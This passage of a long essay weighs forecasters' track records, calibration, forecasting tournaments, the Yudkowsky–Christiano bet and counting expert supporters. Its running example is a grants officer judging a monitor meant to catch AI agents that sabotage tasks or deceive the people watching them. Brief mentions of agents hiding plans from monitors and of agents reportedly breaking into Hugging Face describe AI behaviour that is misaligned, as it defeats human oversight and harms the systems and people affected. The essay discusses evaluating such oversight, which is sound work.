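Three other examples depend on judgement. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team of programmers in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could reprogram itself and set off an intelligence explosion. Companies have since advanced AI with huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better, though Hanson had praised a project that now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's early arguments for AI risk had large gaps, and that Yudkowsky wrote as if they had none. In the mid-2010s,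 Yudkowsky relied heavily on mathematical arguments about how rational agents behave, which critics later found weak. Finally, Garfinkel complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

He concluded that Yudkowsky's record was "at best fairly mixed" and leaned towards dramatic, overconfident claims. He therefore thought people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him.

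### What critics said about the list

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would look better. A reader on LessWrong asked why he hadn't chosen a fair sample instead. The objection is serious, as it was when the company selling the monitor reported only its successes. If a writer has made 60 bold predictions, a critic can probably find six bad ones whether the writer is a good forecaster or a poor one, so the six are weak evidence of poor forecasting.

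The list is somewhat better evidence than that, because Garfinkel was looking for beliefs that had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and nobody has 60 such beliefs. But he later explained that he had left this description out because he wasn't sure he could defend it. He had also argued that cherry-picking is fair when someone is already highly respected and often mentions his own successes. This argument holds for readers who know about the successes, but the newcomers he was worried about may not.

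People also disagree about how to judge individual predictions. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age start an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within a decade, and that the belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one. Yudkowsky thinks that events since his debate with Hanson have supported his views more than Hanson's. Neither man had assigned probabilities to an agreed list of outcomes, so there is no way to score the debate.

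Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his main conclusion. He had given two reasons for trusting Yudkowsky, who had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the arguments, but he had hardly tried to weigh these against the bad predictions. After commenters suggested a more favourable reading of the example about rational agents, he said that he might drop it. He stood by the claim that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that being early doesn't make someone reliable, since one way to be early is to be more confident than the evidence allows.

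### Ideas to take seriously and numbers to adopt

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that researchers with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas and arguments to take seriously, and much less so for deciding which credences to adopt.

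Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an unusually innovative thinker is a separate question from whether their probabilities deserve unusual weight. The safety researcher Rohin Shah added that people who must make decisions now do need the probabilities. He gave the example of a funder who divides money between AI safety and preventing engineered pandemics that could kill everyone. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, preventing such a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them. (Shah had the figure of 99.99% for Yudkowsky at second hand and accepted that it might be wrong.)

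Ngo replied that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's literal numbers. He would correct them for overconfidence and then give the corrected view a share of the weight. Suppose that an organisation's value depends on a claim that Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and everyone else thinks 10% likely. Ngo halves the 90% and gives the result 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

Ignoring Yudkowsky would have given 0.1. Ngo thinks a factor of two seldom changes a grant decision in such an uncertain field. Shah called this "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses", because people who disagree about AI can differ by factors of thousands on how worthwhile a project is. By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah were closer to agreeing that a funder could divide its resources among several worldviews. Shah pointed out that the weights would still matter, since cutting one worldview's weight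 from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

Their disagreement is smaller if one separates deciding which ideas to consider from deciding what to do. A writer who has made a few badly wrong predictions may still be the best guide to which dangers are worth a day's reading, and one good idea can make up for many bad ones. Shah's point is stronger for the grants officer's funding decision, because a budget has to rest on some estimate of the risk.

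Ngo also noticed that people publish different kinds of credence. Suppose that two researchers each have an independent impression of 0.6 that something will happen, while most of their colleagues say 0.2. The first publishes 0.6, while the second adjusts towards the colleagues' view and publishes 0.3. If the event doesn't happen, the second will look like a much better forecaster, although both read the evidence in the same way and the first told readers more about that evidence. Before comparing two records, the officer should find out which kind of credence each person published.

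### Calibration and scoring

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. Consistent miscalibration is easy to correct for. If the events that a person calls 90% likely happen 60% of the time, a listener can treat that person's "90%" as 60%. Ngo proposed correcting Yudkowsky's estimates this way, but his factor of two was a supposition. Measuring the correction takes dozens of scored predictions, and Garfinkel's six examples contain hardly any probabilities.

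A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose the answer to five out of ten questions turns out to be yes. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell which answers are more likely to be yes. A second forecaster says 80% for five of the questions, and the answer is yes for four of them. She says 20% for the other five, and the answer is yes for one. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful.

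The Brier score captures the difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25. The second has a squared error of 0.04 on each of the eight questions where she leaned the right way and 0.64 on each of the other two, which averages 0.16.

Researchers identified the first superforecasters by scoring people this way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 showed that systematic scoring can identify people who forecast much better than others. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts superforecasters at about 1.5% of a group of volunteer forecasters. It also warns that tournament questions are unusually clear-cut,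 because experts write them so that nobody can dispute the answer. Whether AI will escape human control is not a clear-cut question, and superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolved fairly soon.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set out to learn whether good short-term forecasters hold particular views on long-term dangers, and whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and forecast many nearer-term events. They also wrote out their reasons, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuading others.

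The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the long-term results. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. Another wanted live calls instead of written comments. A commenter on the announcement reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unrepresentative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats such risks as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

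Estimates of very small probabilities also seem to depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, people asked for the risk of extinction as odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. A member of the Institute's staff expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but reported no test of this. A gap between 1% and 6% may therefore partly reflect how people handle small numbers.

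By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

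| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Each ratio in the first four rows is a likelihood ratio between the two groups. If the tests were independent, one could multiply them:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A reader who started with even odds on which group understands AI progress better would finish 98% confident in the experts.

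But the tests were not independent, because all four results came from AI improving faster than almost anyone had expected. A superforecaster who had known the MATH result in advance would have raised her estimates for the other three. In the extreme case, each group made only one real judgement, about whether progress would be fast, and fast progress was bound to produce all four results. On that assumption, the experts gave fast progress a probability of about 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, a ratio of 2.5, which raises even odds to 72%. Fast progress in general didn't guarantee a gold medal, so the true ratio is probably somewhat higher than 2.5, but it is far below 65. The experts were surprised too, since on average they gave the results less than a one in four chance.

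Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

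The Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their views on long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, so the scores give little reason to trust the worried forecasters over the calm ones, or the reverse. This doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, because the scores mixed questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress weaken one reason for calm, the belief that powerful AI is far off, but a person can expect rapid progress and still think that people will stay in control.

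More of the questions will resolve in 2030. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments fit such risks badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. A later adversarial collaboration tried to find out directly what divides the two camps.

### The record since then

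Other contests have produced the same pattern. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran one on AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores, and the superforecasters were further off. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated the pace of progress.

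In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. Todd calculates that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that "pure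 fantasy".

Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Publishing one's own misses is a good sign in a forecaster. Like most others, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

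The last 18 months support treating company leaders' short-term statements about what AI will be able to do as roughly right but early. This record doesn't test their statements about safety, and it doesn't make them the best guides to AI in general. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look good in any period when progress is rapid, just as a permanent pessimist about the stock market looks good after a crash. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to promise a lot.

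*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, assessed its early predictions in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. At 75%, events that the scenario fits into 12 months take 16. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, were well behind, with the best model at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%.

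People who grade their own predictions must choose how to calculate the score, and here the choice affected the result. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the individual predictions instead of grouping them by category first, the February figure rose from about 65% to 75%, and the median prediction was 84%. They preferred the lower figure and published all the predictions in a spreadsheet, so anyone can repeat the calculation. They could not grade the scenario's more alarming claims, which are about what AI systems would do once they were far more capable than people.

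Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most of them had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that this would go extremely badly above 10%.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
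| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores much more accurately than the superforecasters of 2022 had, though they were looking only about a year ahead. They underestimated revenue by half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

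Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that they may agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take decades, trusts the tests less than Eli Lifland does as a guide to real-world usefulness. The officer can't determine which of them is right from a year of results on such tests.

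### AI systems as forecasters

Anyone can now ask an AI system for a forecast. In 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest open to human forecasters, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuous comparison called ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched superforecasters.

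Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, so nobody knows how today's superforecasters would do. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. A live contest avoids this problem. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams was 20 points.

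AI systems, then, forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people, but they also underestimate AI progress as people do. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have made this mistake every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. One such miss would prove little, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, but a long run of misses in the same direction is much harder to put down to bad luck. If the officer asks an AI forecaster how soon agents will be able to fool the monitor, he should expect the predicted date to be too late.

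He might prefer to ask whether agents would commit less sabotage if the foundation paid for the monitor. That question calls for a conditional forecast. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters.

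### A bet between two people

Tournaments compare groups, but comparing two people requires a question on which they gave different probabilities. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, looked for such a question and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%.

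If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would be 16/8, or 2. Christiano called this one bit of credit, since a bit is a factor of two. If no AI won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be 92/84, or about 1.1, roughly an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he backed the less likely outcome.

In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold level with 35 points out of 42. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that it sat two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, as human contestants do. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. By the simple calculation, someone who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, or 67% against 33%.

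Christiano had at first recommended this, but withdrew it after a reader called it far too strong. The reader would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05. Neither man had thought about the Olympiad for more than a few hours, so the bet partly tested two quick guesses about a contest and had little to do with their real disagreement. The result was stronger evidence about AI than about the two forecasters. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

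Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought the medal would probably not happen, so it would also be wrong to say that Yudkowsky predicted it. Christiano's 8% was close to the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave. Other people did better. One reader of Christiano's post said 30%, and another had just pushed the price on a public betting market down from 58% to 40%.

It takes many bets like this to show who predicts better. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky gains one bit 16% of the time and loses 0.13 bits the other 84%, an average gain of about 0.05 bits per bet. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1, or 4.3 bits, would take nearly 90 independent bets, and Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find even one. They disagreed about larger matters, such as whether the world economy will double within four years before AI transforms it, but those would resolve too late to help anyone choose between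 them.

The wording was also ambiguous. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest took place, so both could have claimed to be right if the medal had come in November 2025. Christiano had to explain on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which version he had agreed to. The original challenge had also required the AI's makers to release it openly, a condition Yudkowsky thought foolish.

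### Luck, and what to ask of a record

A short record can be excellent by chance. If 320 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about ten will get all five right, and those ten are the ones other people will hear about.

*Track Records*, by the philosopher Alice Huang, uses a computer model to study what happens when a community follows the people with the best records of prediction. In the model, scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once a round and can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far. When the scientists also adjusted their beliefs towards those with the best records, they became less accurate on average than when each relied only on their own tosses. In the early rounds, some of the scientists with the best records had just been lucky, and the others moved towards their mistakes. After that, everyone's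 predictions were so similar that the records could no longer show who was better.

Most of the problem went away when the scientists ignored records for the first 50 rounds. Following the best forecasters then made them considerably more accurate. Having half of them choose advisers at random helped a little. Real scientists share evidence and arguments as well as conclusions, and Huang notes that a similar model in which people learn more slowly whom to trust gives a better result. But AI forecasting is much like her early rounds, because there are only a few years of scored predictions and one surprise accounts for much of the difference between the people who did well and those who did badly.

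Suppose the renowned researcher tells the grants officer that she has a good record because she foresaw years ago that AI agents would try to deceive the people watching them. He can ask five questions before he raises the likelihood ratio he assigns to her endorsement.

1. When did she say it? A post with a public date is better than a recollection, because people remember their forecasts as closer to the truth than they were.
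2. What would have counted as being wrong? "Agents will sometimes deceive us" could hardly fail. "By the end of 2025, a leading model will hide its plans in at least one test run in a hundred" could have.
3. What would an easy rule have predicted? If agents were already deceiving people in tests when she wrote, "this will continue" would have scored as well as she did.
4. What else did she predict? He needs the misses as well as the hits, and ideally a list that neither she nor a critic chose.
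5. Is it the same kind of question? Knowing that agents would try to deceive their monitors is some evidence that she understands agents. It says less about whether this monitor will catch them.

Few people will pass all five, and the stranger may have no record at all. If the foundation pays for a trial, the officer can start a record for both the stranger and the researcher. Before the trial begins, he asks each for the probability that the monitor will catch at least nine in ten of the planted acts of sabotage. He should also get them to agree on what counts as catching an agent, for example whether an alarm counts if it sounds after the damage is done. Suppose the researcher answers 85% and the stranger 30%. If the monitor succeeds, the ratio is 85/30, or 2.8, in the researcher's favour. If it fails, the ratio is 70/15, or 4.7, in the stranger's. The officer should temper either figure,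 as Christiano did, because one trial amounts to only one question.

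## Counting supporters without counting the same opinion twice

A trial of the monitor would take months, and other people will take sides in the meantime. Suppose ten people who know the subject have publicly stated a view. The renowned researcher and seven others think the monitor works, while the stranger and one other person think it doesn't. How much weight the eight-to-two majority deserves depends on how the eight came to agree.

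The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majorities in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem, in which an odd number of people (to avoid ties) vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that their successes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% of the time in a group of eleven. If each person's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the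 majority less likely to be right. When each person is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of eleven is right only 25% of the time.

With people who are right 70% of the time, each verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The two opponents cancel two of the supporters, which leaves six:

(7/3)⁶ ≈ 161

From even odds, the officer should be more than 99% confident that the monitor works. But if the other seven supporters merely repeat what the researcher said, he has one opinion against two:

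(7/3) × (3/7)² = 3/7

The odds are now 3 to 7, so the monitor probably doesn't work. The officer sees the same ten names in both cases.

### Agreement between people who have never met

Opinions can lack independence even when nobody copies anyone else. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the same cause can still mislead them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of such causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a noisy or overheated room.

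Suppose all ten people rely on the same published experiments. On three questions out of four, such experiments support the right answer, and each reader gets it right 85% of the time. On the fourth, they support the wrong answer, and each reader is right only 25% of the time. Each person is still right 70% of the time. But a split of eight to two now has a likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of 161, and the officer should be 75% confident. More readers wouldn't help, because the majority of a million readers would still be wrong about one time in four.

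Treating the shared evidence as fixed does not fully rescue the theorem. The remaining mistakes are each reader's own, but most readers are wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the assumption of competence fails in those cases. The encyclopedia's entry therefore defends the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable and rejects the claim that huge ones are infallible.

Barnett gives an extreme case in *Belief Dependence*. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people use their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two about equally likely, because the millions supply only one method's result, even if each of them discovered that method independently. Forecasters who put the same numbers into the same model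 of AI progress are in much the same position as the millions.

### Do followers count for nothing?

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener has taken the guru's opinion into account, how much should a follower's agreement add? The answer is a second likelihood ratio:

P(follower agrees | guru believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(follower agrees | guru believes it, and it is false)

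A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1/1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Followers do add evidence if they are more likely to agree with the guru when he is right than when he is wrong. They might have run their own experiment, or listened to his reasons and looked for flaws. For example, if a colleague always confirms the researcher's correct verdicts and catches half of her mistakes, the colleague's agreement has a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, which is almost as good as the 7/3 from someone who worked alone.

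Goldman therefore denies that the larger side deserves more trust just because it is larger. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not tell a layperson to side with the creationists, because he thinks they depend more on their leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people may presume experts' opinions are independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that experts in one field very often share some influence, so independence is a poor default. His reply applies fairly well to AI safety, where many researchers read the same forums and know one another.

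David Coady, another philosopher, thinks Goldman's principle is false in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecast. A meteorologist in Porto Alegre predicts a cold day, and several sensible people who know her record believe her. They can be good judges of meteorologists even if they would be bad at the job themselves, so their trust is evidence that her forecast is worth believing.

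Suppose the officer thinks the researcher is equally likely to be reliable, and right 90% of the time, or unreliable, and right only half the time. He then expects her to be right 70% of the time. A safety manager at another company examines her past work and decides to adopt her view. If the manager would do this for 80% of reliable researchers and 20% of unreliable ones, the officer's confidence that she is reliable rises to 80%, and his confidence in her verdict rises to 82%. More managers adopting her view could raise his confidence in the verdict further, but never above 90%, because even a reliable researcher is wrong one time in ten and none of the managers has tested the monitor.

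Barnett's test, which fits both philosophers' cases, is whether one could have predicted the agreement in advance. If the researcher's assistants repeat everything she says, the officer can predict what they will say, and Goldman is right that they add nothing. The officer couldn't have known that the safety manager would find her record convincing, so Coady is right that the manager's agreement adds evidence. That evidence comes from the manager's favourable assessment of her record, so if the officer already knows about the assessment, hearing the manager repeat the researcher's verdict tells him nothing more.

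This test also applies to people who follow a crowd. Barnett describes someone who asks three friends for the answer to a logic problem and adopts the most common answer. She may well be more accurate than any of the three, but a listener who has already heard all three learns nothing from her. The same is true of a researcher who adjusts her published probabilities towards the average view in her field, so it is better to count the impressions people formed independently.

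Coady extends his argument to rumours. He thinks they are usually some evidence that they are true, since people who care about their credibility don't pass on stories that sound false. A review of his book *What to Believe Now* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a plausible and interesting story can spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. The review also catches a mistake in the book that came from a story growing as it was retold. Coady wrote that Tom Ridge, a former US Homeland Security Secretary, had admitted that the Bush administration manipulated terror alerts for political gain. His source, a blog post, said that Ridge had felt pushed to raise the alert level before an election. In Ridge's memoir, two colleagues urge him to raise it, he wonders about their motives, and the level stays the same.

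### How sensible people end up copying

An information cascade can form even when everyone behaves reasonably. For example, specialists might announce their verdicts on the monitor one at a time. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. The first two say that the monitor works. The third person's test indicates that it doesn't, but two tests outweigh one, so she says that it works. The fourth knows that she would have said so whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, so a thousand people may end up agreeing on the basis of two tests.

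If specialists follow their own test results whenever the earlier verdicts are tied, the cascade settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If eleven specialists announced their test results simultaneously, the majority would be wrong only 8% of the time. The later specialists in the cascade had useful evidence, but nobody could infer it from their verdicts. One of them could have broken the cascade by publishing her test result along with her verdict.

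*Dangers of deference*, a 2022 essay by the LessWrong writer TsviBT, lists ways that such copying harms a community. Deference feeds cascades because people count the same original evidence several times. Their errors become correlated, so the whole group can neglect a promising approach at once. People who copy an opinion also don't copy the details that produced it, so they can't revise it correctly. Suppose the officer adopts the researcher's confidence in the monitor without learning that it depends on agents writing out their plans. If next year's agents write down much less of their reasoning, he won't know to lower his confidence.

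TsviBT adds that people who intend to defer anyway have little reason to gather information. They may also guess at a leader's beliefs from the leader's public behaviour, some of which is public relations. These problems get worse when people choose whom to follow by how many others already do. TsviBT accepts that deferring often makes sense, but a commenter thought the essay described the costs and neglected large gains in efficiency and probably in accuracy. The essay includes no measurements, so it can't settle how the costs compare with the gains.

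There is a little evidence about who defers to whom from an October 2022 survey of 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They said whose views they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, meaning when very capable AI will arrive. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra had written a long report on the subject for the funder Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reached their views independently.

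Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents were probably not typical even of the two forums, and it didn't ask how much weight they gave each name. The answer "Myself" is also hard to interpret. One person who discussed the results admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had shaped what felt like a personal view. The post that advertised the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, urged people to name their sources for this reason. The results are now out of date, since AI has advanced a great deal since 2022 and forecasts have changed.

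Expert surveys avoid one cause of cascades because respondents don't see earlier replies. A few extreme answers also barely change the median. According to a summary of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, an analysis of several such surveys, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. But the median will still be wrong if most respondents make the same mistake, such as the underestimate of AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

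### What a signature shows

Open letters make it easy to count supporters. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Yann LeCun did not.

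A person who put the risk at 1% could sign that sentence as honestly as one who put it at 90%, so we can learn little from the signatures about how large the risk is. They also don't show what most experts think, because in a field of 5,000 people, organisers could find 350 willing signers whether 10% of the field agreed or 60%. But a few eminent names on the list were enough to refute the common claim that no serious scientist worried about extinction.

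In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these are tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. An employee who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could sign the letter, so citing the signers as supporters of an immediate pause attributes to them a view they didn't state.

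The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Later signers could see who had already signed. The most prominent names included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI also supported the effort as a company, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces. Signing is easier for employees whose managers have already signed, and some may have felt that it was expected. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of private conviction than if their managers had objected.

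The signers also had recent news in common. A week before the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. If that event was easy to misread, a thousand signers could have misread it in the same way. But employees also see their own company's unreleased models, so signers from different companies bring partly separate evidence. Some of this evidence appears in the personal comments that 76 signers had added by the time the list reached 1,171 names. Dawn Song of Meta cites two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Matthew Rahtz of Google writes that the pace of progress came as a shock even after three years of evaluating AI. Readers can learn more from a comment like Song's than from another hundred names, because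 others can check the tests it cites.

Only employees of such companies could sign, which left out academics, officials and most of the people a slowdown would affect. The letter doesn't give the number of eligible employees, and its 1,171 signatures would be 59% of 2,000 employees but only 6% of 20,000. Nobody can tell from the list whether an employee who didn't sign disagreed, feared trouble at work, disliked the request to the US government or never saw the letter.

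A missing signature can also mislead. Willison notes that Anthropic was missing from another letter that summer, which defended open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later, the company published its own position, saying it had never advocated banning them, so it would have been wrong to count its absence as support for a ban.

Every name should count, though, when the aim is to measure public support for coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The letter describes companies under pressure not to slow down alone, so each needs to know whether the others would slow down too. An employee who signs only because colleagues did still adds to the public support for coordination, even though the signature is no extra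 evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Testing for independence

The officer can ask each of the eight supporters how they know the monitor works. Different methods are the best sign that their opinions are independent. One person might have planted sabotage and counted what the monitor caught, while another studied how training changes what agents write. A flaw in the first method is unlikely to affect the second.

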